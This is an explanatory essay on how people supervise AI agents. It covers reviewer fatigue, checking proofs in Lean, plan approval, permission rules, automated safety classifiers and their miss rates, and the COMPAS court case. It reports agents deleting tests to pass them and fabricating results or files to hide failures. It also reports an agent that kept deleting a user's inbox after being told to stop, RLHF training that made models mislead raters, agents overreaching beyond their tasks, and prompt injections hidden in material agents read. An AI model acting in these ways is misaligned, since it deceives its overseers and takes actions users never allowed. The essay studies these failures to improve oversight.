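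Brandwine explains this by normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. The fatigue in Turan's model may lift after a night's sleep, but a reviewer who has learned over several weeks that nothing bad happens when they skim will still skim the next morning. Breaks and shorter shifts would therefore help less with this habit than with fatigue. Planted errors might help more if reviewers find out which ones they missed, because skimming would then have a visible consequence.

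The article gives Brandwine's opinion without measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that don't need constant approval. Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident in which Amazon lost orders, which involved advice an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by adding senior engineer reviews of changes made with AI. This is consistent with Brandwine's view if the engineers get few enough changes to read each one properly. If the number of changes grows and the number of senior engineers doesn't, they will eventually have too many to read properly, like other people who approve an agent's work all day.

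## Can people judge work that is beyond their own ability?

Giving senior engineers enough time to read each change helps only if they can tell a good change from a bad one. They probably can while they know more than the agent about the system it is changing. An agent that is better than they are at the whole job is harder to supervise, but they may still be able to do it, because people can often recognize a right answer they could not have found themselves.

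### Why checking can be easier than doing

Mathematics has an unusually clear example. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find.

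The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the map out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others, the last of which is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0. The other two outputs also match, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Anyone who can do the algebra can therefore confirm that the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

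Finding the map was much harder. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant had to cancel out, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. But *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a computer-checked verification dated the same day as the announcement. People could be certain of the result before they understood it. Tao worked out a geometric explanation for most of the construction, but still had no fully satisfying reason why one crucial step works.

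A counterexample is easy to check because it is a single object that anyone can test. A claim that something doesn't exist is usually much harder to check. If an agent reports a bug, it can supply an input that triggers the bug, and even a novice can run the program and watch it fail. If the agent reports that no bugs remain, the user has to think of everything that could still go wrong. Similarly, a traveller can easily see what a flight costs, but has to repeat the search to confirm that it was the cheapest available.

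Approving an agent's action usually means accepting the harder kind of claim, that nothing about the action is harmful. This may help explain why the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily identified faults that made the checks fail but missed most of the hidden faults.

### What a proof checker settles

A long proof is harder to check than a counterexample. A specialist may be able to follow every step, but one wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. Its announcement, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought after expert feedback that at least five attempts were probably correct, but reviewers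 had found a mistake in one it had been confident about.

Expert review is much harder to arrange when an AI produces hundreds of proofs at once. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

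A formal proof avoids this kind of mistake. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, often with a program called Lean. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included any.

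An AI can also write the code that makes its own work checkable. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found ten new results for roughly $2,000 in computing, then turned each argument into a Lean certificate. A reader doesn't have to trust the model or match its mathematical ability, because Lean rejects a proof whose steps don't follow.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, but a person still has to decide whether it is the right theorem. Xena gives an example of Lean code stating that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct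 proof of the wrong theorem.

This happens in practice, though usually without any deception. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Reading the formal statement can also take a lot of work. The statement of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

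Supervising an agent is similarly difficult because users rarely state everything they want. Someone who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts has given it one condition that a computer can check, and the agent could satisfy it by deleting the tests. The user actually wants the right people to be able to log in and everyone else to be kept out, along with many other things they haven't thought to mention. No program can settle whether an action serves the user in this wider sense, because nobody has written down everything the user wants.

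An organisation can still make parts of the job as easy to check as a Lean proof. A program can confirm that an agent changed only the permitted files, or that its payments add up to the invoiced total. The more of these conditions the organisation can write down, the less its reviewers need to match the agent's ability. Reviewers still have to judge whether the conditions are the right ones and whether any important ones are missing.

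### When the agent is better than its reviewer

Without such a check, adding a less able person can make the results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found. A simple calculation shows why this happens and why the problem should grow as agents improve.

Suppose that an agent does a job correctly with probability *a*. The reviewer rejects faulty work with probability *c* and sound work with probability *f*. After rejecting something, the reviewer does the job personally and succeeds with probability *h*. Reviewing then improves the results only if

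(1 − *a*) × *c* × *h* > *a* × *f* × (1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of jobs that the reviewer rescues, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer would succeed half the time, *h* drops out and *c*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). If the agent is right 80% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to reject faulty work as sound work. The ratio must exceed nine if the agent is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time.

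With the most basic prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were about 5.4 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a safe one. With the best display, they refused many more unsafe requests but also more safe ones, so the ratio was still about 5.3. Reviewers with that ratio would improve the 80% agent's work but make the 90% agent's work worse. The volunteers were judging safety, not quality, so this only illustrates the size of the problem.

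The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, which is wrong for dangerous actions. A less capable person may still be worth keeping to approve deletions long after they have stopped improving the agent's code.

An agent with record benchmark scores is not necessarily better than its reviewer at the reviewer's own job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the article. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff could still find that the best models fell short of the standard they set for their own work.

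### Judging research proposals

Some work has no quick test, so the only standard is what experts think. AI safety research is often like this, because it tries to reduce risks from systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models could judge proposals for such research. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them.

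The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably, but the gap between the models and the researchers is fairly convincing.

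Models that were strong at other work didn't always judge well. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here.

This is good news for human reviewers, but the experts' 77% comes from cases chosen because an expert found them clear. When the researchers first scored proposals on their own, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Most choices between proposals would be harder than these.

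Some of the original disagreement was easy to fix through discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, for example, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique would turn out (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%). Discussion can't show which of two forecasts is right. If an organisation relies on one expert to approve an agent's research plans, the decision may depend heavily on which expert it asks.

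Part of Fable 5's shortfall also seems specific to the test. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did badly on the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The experts' lead may not extend to other kinds of research. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas across 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores matched the experts' scores about as closely as the experts' scores matched each other (average correlations of 0.59 and 0.57). The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least.

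People may therefore keep an advantage in some work that has no quick test, but their judgments in such work are hard to confirm. Handing the judgment to another model isn't an obvious solution. *rTaste* (2026) cites evidence that language models are strongly biased towards judging proposals sound.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

A reviewer who can't check the substance of an answer may judge it by its presentation, which is a poor guide to the quality of AI-written research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which experts judged AI proposals to be worse than published human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

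The usual way of training language models could make this worse. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters can't spot an error, the model gets the same reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not make it better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The researchers had not set out to train the model to mislead.

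This is direct evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but the effect may differ in size for agents. The models were small by 2026 standards, and people with more time or a way to run thorough tests might have done better. Rewarding a model for passing tests does less to train it to impress people, though the model could still learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues think that training agents on tired users' approvals could create a feedback loop, because summaries that are easier to skim give the next version's users even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, whenever developers measure approval as a stand-in for correct work that someone has properly examined.

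They also worry about an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect. Such an agent could hide a problem through its choice of plan, explanation or timing. In research they cite, agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure by reporting unsupported results, substituting other sources or making up files. This shows that agents sometimes conceal failures, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so because tired reviewers approved their work.

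The loop as a whole is still a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. They suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. Developers could weaken the loop by not treating users' approvals as evidence of success unless somebody has independently checked a sample of them. Mitchell and colleagues see developers' growing reliance on feedback from other AI models as weakening human correction, but it should also weaken this loop, because a tired user's approval would matter less in training.

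### Whether supervising agents erodes the skills it needs

Lisanne Bainbridge also warned, in a 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation", that automation gives people fewer chances to practise the work, even though they must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. The operators of the industrial plants Bainbridge was writing about had often learned to run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the same concern about Allegheny call screeners who had never worked without a risk score.

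Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent does more of a job, its user spends less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and working through problems. The user also loses track of what the system is doing. Serious failures are rare, so when one happens the user is out of practice and doesn't know what led to it. Beginners may be worse off, because someone who starts by delegating the work may never learn enough to judge it.

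Reviewers' skill may matter more for catching errors than for tasks like reviewing risk scores. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, more skilled programmers found more of the hidden faults. But when reviewing risk scores, even professionals were no more likely to reject biased advice than fair advice.

The evidence for skill loss is weaker than the argument suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It cites early evidence of reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. That is consistent with less effort, but it doesn't show that they got worse at writing or at spotting errors. Developers have also described feeling detached from the code they are meant to review. Their accounts are useful evidence of what the work is like, but people are poor judges of whether their own skills have declined.

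Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

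This measures the effect Bainbridge worried about, in which trained professionals do worse without the machine after getting used to it. But the researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use the AI, so another change over the same period could explain part of the drop. These doctors also still did the examinations themselves. An agent's user often gives up more of the work, so the loss of skill could be larger, but that is an inference.

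Supervision doesn't have to erode people's skill. Programmers went on to find many more hidden faults after Dissanayake and colleagues told them which of their earlier solutions had been wrong. They were practising the same skill that checking an agent's code requires. Supervision may erode skill when errors are rare and reviewers don't find out what they missed, and most supervision happens under those conditions.

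The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent demands more of its user than a search engine does, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The second reply seems right for habits that depend on knowing a particular agent's weaknesses, which can change with each release. It is less convincing for general habits, such as always testing a refund before trusting a billing program.

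Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Proponents of the false-assurance critique partly agree, but they note that a person needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better with more information, so better tools can help. But those volunteers were alert and expecting trouble, and a better display can't make up for a reviewer who has stopped reading or never learned the subject.

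The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while organisations need oversight now. They add that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. The first reply is stronger, because occasional failures aren't enough to justify human review. An agent that sometimes fails could still be safer without a reviewer who makes its work worse.

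To limit skill loss, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. This is plausible, though it uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save. They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Planted errors would reveal a decline in reviewers' performance whatever its cause, so an organisation could use them without first working out how much skill its reviewers are losing. But someone has to create realistic errors and know the right answers, which becomes harder as the agent's work moves beyond what anyone in the organisation can do.

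## Do other ways of supervising agents work better than approving each action?

Green's critique concerns a person judging a single output at the moment of decision, as someone does when answering a permission prompt. People can also supervise an agent by approving its plan, interrupting it, reviewing its finished work or setting limits before it starts, and they can leave individual actions to an automated check. Poor results with prompts don't show whether these other methods work.

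### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which could mean, as Anthropic suggests, that people look harder at plans. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of changes do give reviewers the most information, but agents ask for approval of them least often. Prompts for single commands are the most common and give the least information.

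A high rejection rate still doesn't prove good judgment. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans are seriously faulty. One user spots all ten and also rejects 29 sound plans because they would prefer another approach. Another user can't tell good plans from bad and rejects the same number, 39, at random, which catches about four of the faulty ones. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and a user may reject one only because they have remembered something they forgot to ask for.

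Even someone who judges plans perfectly can't review decisions the agent hasn't made yet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this problem in the first of their three studies, in which 12 people used the web-browsing agent themselves. The participants could edit its plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common failure, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

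A sensible plan to look up the ticket prices would not have revealed this. The participants did better on the other tasks, with one wrong result in nine attempts to order a pizza and five in ten attempts to collect recipes. They were new to the agent and running three tasks at once, so practised users might catch more. Plan approval is probably most useful against mistakes visible from the start, such as a plan to delete a database the user wanted to keep.

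### Interrupting the agent

The best data on what people do when they stop approving each action come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code use published in February. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

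Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns.

Users' reasons for interrupting are better evidence of whether interrupting protects anyone. An AI model classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). The study is good evidence that experienced users steer their agents. Some of their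 corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, so the evidence that they stop harm is weak.

Experience may not explain the difference either. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been confident programmers from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that its default settings encouraged new users to approve each action. It adds that software is unusually easy to test, so the same change may come more slowly in other fields.

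Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and react. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch an agent for that long. The agent also has to stop when told. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting", and carried on when she told it to stop. A request in ordinary language works only if the agent follows it, unlike a control outside the model.

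An agent that stops to ask a question puts less strain on its user's attention. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. But these questions help only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure. The aquarium agent guessed when it could have asked what to do about the missing price.

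### Reviewing finished work

A person reviewing finished work doesn't have to keep up with the agent but still has to find its mistakes. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people completed answers with three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the question required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so some may have had errors that were easier to find.

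The participants' explanations make the weak result for the flowchart more believable. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Similarly, a user who has just approved a sensible plan may be too ready to believe the agent carried it out properly.

The third study turned the checklist into the full display, which left people more confident in their mistakes without helping them catch more errors. Overall accuracy was 77% with the full display and 73% with the standard one. The difference arose only because people using the standard display rejected two correct answers.

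The case for reviewing work at the end must therefore rest on more than better summaries. A stronger argument is that some finished work, such as a change to a saved file, can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be undone. That information would help users decide which actions they can safely review later.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes. A reviewer could judge the steps together, but anything irreversible, such as publishing data, would still have to wait for the review.

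### Setting limits in advance

Limits on an agent's actions work even when its user is tired or away. An agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment, even if someone carelessly approves it. But a person still has to choose the limits, and many people would rather not decide in advance.

Yan had one group decide whether to approve each of an agent's actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Another 35 people supervised the same simulated day, but first chose a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The group with standing rules blocked 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, about 40%, while the group that reviewed each action blocked 59.6%.

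The rules did badly mainly because they left most decisions for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about 199 of the overreaching actions, and they approved 133 of those. "Never" rules blocked another 31 actions, while "allow" rules let 15 through. Every action involving private information in the experiment was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People didn't know what the agent would do later, so keeping the decision open was understandable.

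Surprisingly, people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. The experiment doesn't show why. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the two groups also didn't see exactly the same prompts, which could explain the difference. Participants reported feeling in control under every method, including the one that blocked the least.

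A permission rule protects people better when it sets a specific limit on the agent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tried a design in which "always allow" applies only within a specific boundary, instead of giving the agent unrestricted use of a tool. Of its 16 participants, 13 had said that they normally clicked "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three said that they read prompts carefully. The design limits what the agent can do even when people click in a hurry, so it doesn't rely on them becoming more attentive. Sixteen people are too few to establish how well it works.

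Limits on access also can't ensure that an agent does the right job. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. For example, an agent with permission to edit customer records can edit the wrong customer's record. Limits reduce the worst damage an agent can do, but a person or another system still has to check the work it does within them.

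### Using another model to check actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated check that now does much of this judging. Fixed rules allow routine actions, and a separate AI model checks those that could do more harm before they run. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks again with more careful reasoning.

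The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations to keep the agent from persuading the model to make a bad decision. This gives the model an advantage over the people who accepted wrong answers because the agent's account of its process sounded reasonable.

Used alone, the quick stage missed 6.6% of 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the careful stage reduced the unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

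Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check, and the miss rate across the test sets fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also helped with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, although it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. But the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything the agent would do on its own, so the 7% doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary work.

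Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more misses in an independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but didn't specify how much the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. The check missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, with an uncertainty range of 73.8% to 87.4%. Among only the actions it actually judged, the check missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

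| Test of the automated check | Harmful or overreaching actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% of a separate set |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | No figure |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | No figure |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the check judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

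Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. They tested the check in or before April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since, so the current version may do better. They also made their requests ambiguous on purpose, but people often give vague instructions, and a check that works well against obvious attacks may be much worse at identifying what a user meant to allow.

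Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using data from accounts that had agreed to share it. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained unrequested harm scoring 7 or more, compared with 2.4% under the automated check. Unrequested harm was more common under manual approval at every severity level tested.

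But users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and those who follow that advice move some of the most dangerous work into the manual group. That could produce a gap between the groups even if the check were no better than a person.

Flagging could also produce a difference between the two modes. Suppose that six of every 1,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag all six. If the systems flag 95 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 1,000 checked ones, serious harm will appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged checked sessions. These flagging rates are invented, but the published percentages can't rule them out. A fairer comparison would randomly choose which new users start with the check and count serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

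### Does the check create its own false assurance?

An automated check avoids fatigue, which is one cause of false assurance. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted, while people got worse. An automated check is also easier to test than a person, because researchers can replay the same actions after every update and an outside group can publish unfavorable results, as Ji and colleagues did.

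Users may still trust the check too much. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the main risks with it on are "far lower than the average human reviewer". This could well be true, but the average reviewer approves most dangerous commands, so an agent could be safer with the check than with human approval and still not be safe enough to leave alone. A busy user could easily take Wu's claim to mean that the agent can be left alone.

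Test results can also overstate how much the check helps. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models with the check on. But the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the check adds.

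Anthropic first presented the check as a substantial improvement for people who were skipping permission prompts altogether, and conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It is now the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many people will therefore use it without considering its miss rate, and they may watch the agent less closely than they should.

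The miss rates alone don't show whether users relax in this way. A direct test would give everyone the same agent with the check on, let only some of them see that it is on, and compare how many faults each group finds in the work. If the people who could see the check found fewer faults, it would be making them worse supervisors, though it could still prevent more harm than they did.

The advice to review high-stakes changes yourself is sensible, but a user has to know when such a change is coming, and an agent working under the check may not stop to announce it. The advice works better as a rule that makes the agent ask before it acts on a live system. Anthropic says that permission rules still apply before the check, except for very broad rules that allow the agent to run code. Requiring the agent to ask only in these cases would also keep the prompts few enough for users to take seriously,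 which is better under Turan's capacity model.

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own, however. In a third group of Yan's participants, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and asked the person to approve the other ten, including all seven that overreached. People blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% in the group asked to approve all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't disprove the capacity model, but it suggests that people can approve the wrong actions even when they aren't tired.

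### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation that keeps people in charge of high-stakes changes needs to know whether those people catch errors. It could find out by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It could also compare plan approval, review of finished work and automated checks by testing each on the same planted errors.

Another proposal is to test the agent, for example by asking it to summarize a file that someone has deliberately deleted. An honest agent should report that the file is missing. If it writes a summary anyway, reviewers learn not to rely on what it says about its own work.

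Planted errors are better for detecting that a whole review process has stopped working than for ranking individual reviewers, because results for any one person accumulate slowly. Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If they review 100 actions a day and one of them is a plant, collecting those 20 results takes four working weeks. A team of ten would produce 200 results in the same time, enough to estimate the team's average catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

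Frequently planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people catch more errors when they expect them. That helps while the testing continues, but the measured catch rate wouldn't apply to a team that later stopped the tests. The rate also covers only the kinds of errors that were planted, so a reviewer who catches every crude deletion command might still miss a subtle data leak.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose job depends on catching planted bad actions can get a perfect score by refusing every action, so an employer would also have to count the sound actions the reviewer refuses.

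## Does having a human approver create false comfort and shift the blame?

The second half of Green's critique is that organisations adopt a system more readily, or examine it less closely, because a person is there to check it, and that this person then takes blame that belongs to someone with more control. Showing that reviewers catch few errors isn't enough to establish this. An employer that has never tested its reviewers by planting errors can still point to its reviewers when a customer, a journalist or a court asks whether a system is safe.

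A reviewer who misses every error is useless, but hasn't made anyone complacent if the agency would have bought the same software and tested it just as little without a reviewer. Reviewers who catch most errors could still create false comfort if everyone assumed they caught all of them.

### How a judge's discretion helped a risk score through court

Green's main example of false comfort is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. In court, the sentencing judge cited this rating, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime as reasons for ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to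 11 years in total, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and concluded that the judge had given it "little or no weight".

The justices knew that COMPAS's maker kept the formula secret, that some studies suggested the tool overstated the risk posed by minority offenders, and that nobody had finished checking its accuracy on Wisconsin's population. They relied on warnings and judges' discretion to address these problems. They also barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but listed diverting low-risk offenders from prison among its proper uses, and it is hard to see how a judge could follow both instructions.

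The opinion is good evidence that having a human decision-maker helped a doubtful tool win approval. The justices wrote that letting a score determine the sentence would raise due process problems, so the judge's discretion was part of their legal reason for allowing COMPAS. Their other reasons included that New York had found the tool satisfactory and that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history. The case also brought new warnings, so in one respect judges had to look at COMPAS more critically afterwards.

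Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, soon cited the ruling. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it announced that the state could keep using the product and quoted the court's condition that judges use it properly. But none of this shows that Wisconsin would have tested COMPAS sooner, or stopped using it, if judges had had no discretion.

Other organisations have defended their tools in the same way. Green quotes Allegheny County's claim that its child welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff used their own discretion. This reassurance was partly justified, since the county's call screeners did override many faulty scores. Such statements show that organisations use reviewers to reassure people, but not how much less scrutiny the systems received as a result.

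### Does being able to intervene make people more comfortable?

The most direct test is an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at one Swiss university, to predict how American high school students had done in a maths test. Participants could get a prediction from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

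People who could change the algorithm's predictions chose to use it 73% of the time, compared with 66% for people who couldn't. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although those predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. They were slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of the algorithm's predictions than the rest (60% compared with 64%).

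The power to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in a worse result. The loss of accuracy was tiny, though, and participants were choosing between two sources of advice, not deciding whether to use an algorithm at all. The experiment measured the comfort of the people doing the checking, whereas Green is mostly worried about legislators, agency heads and the public, who relax because somebody else is checking.

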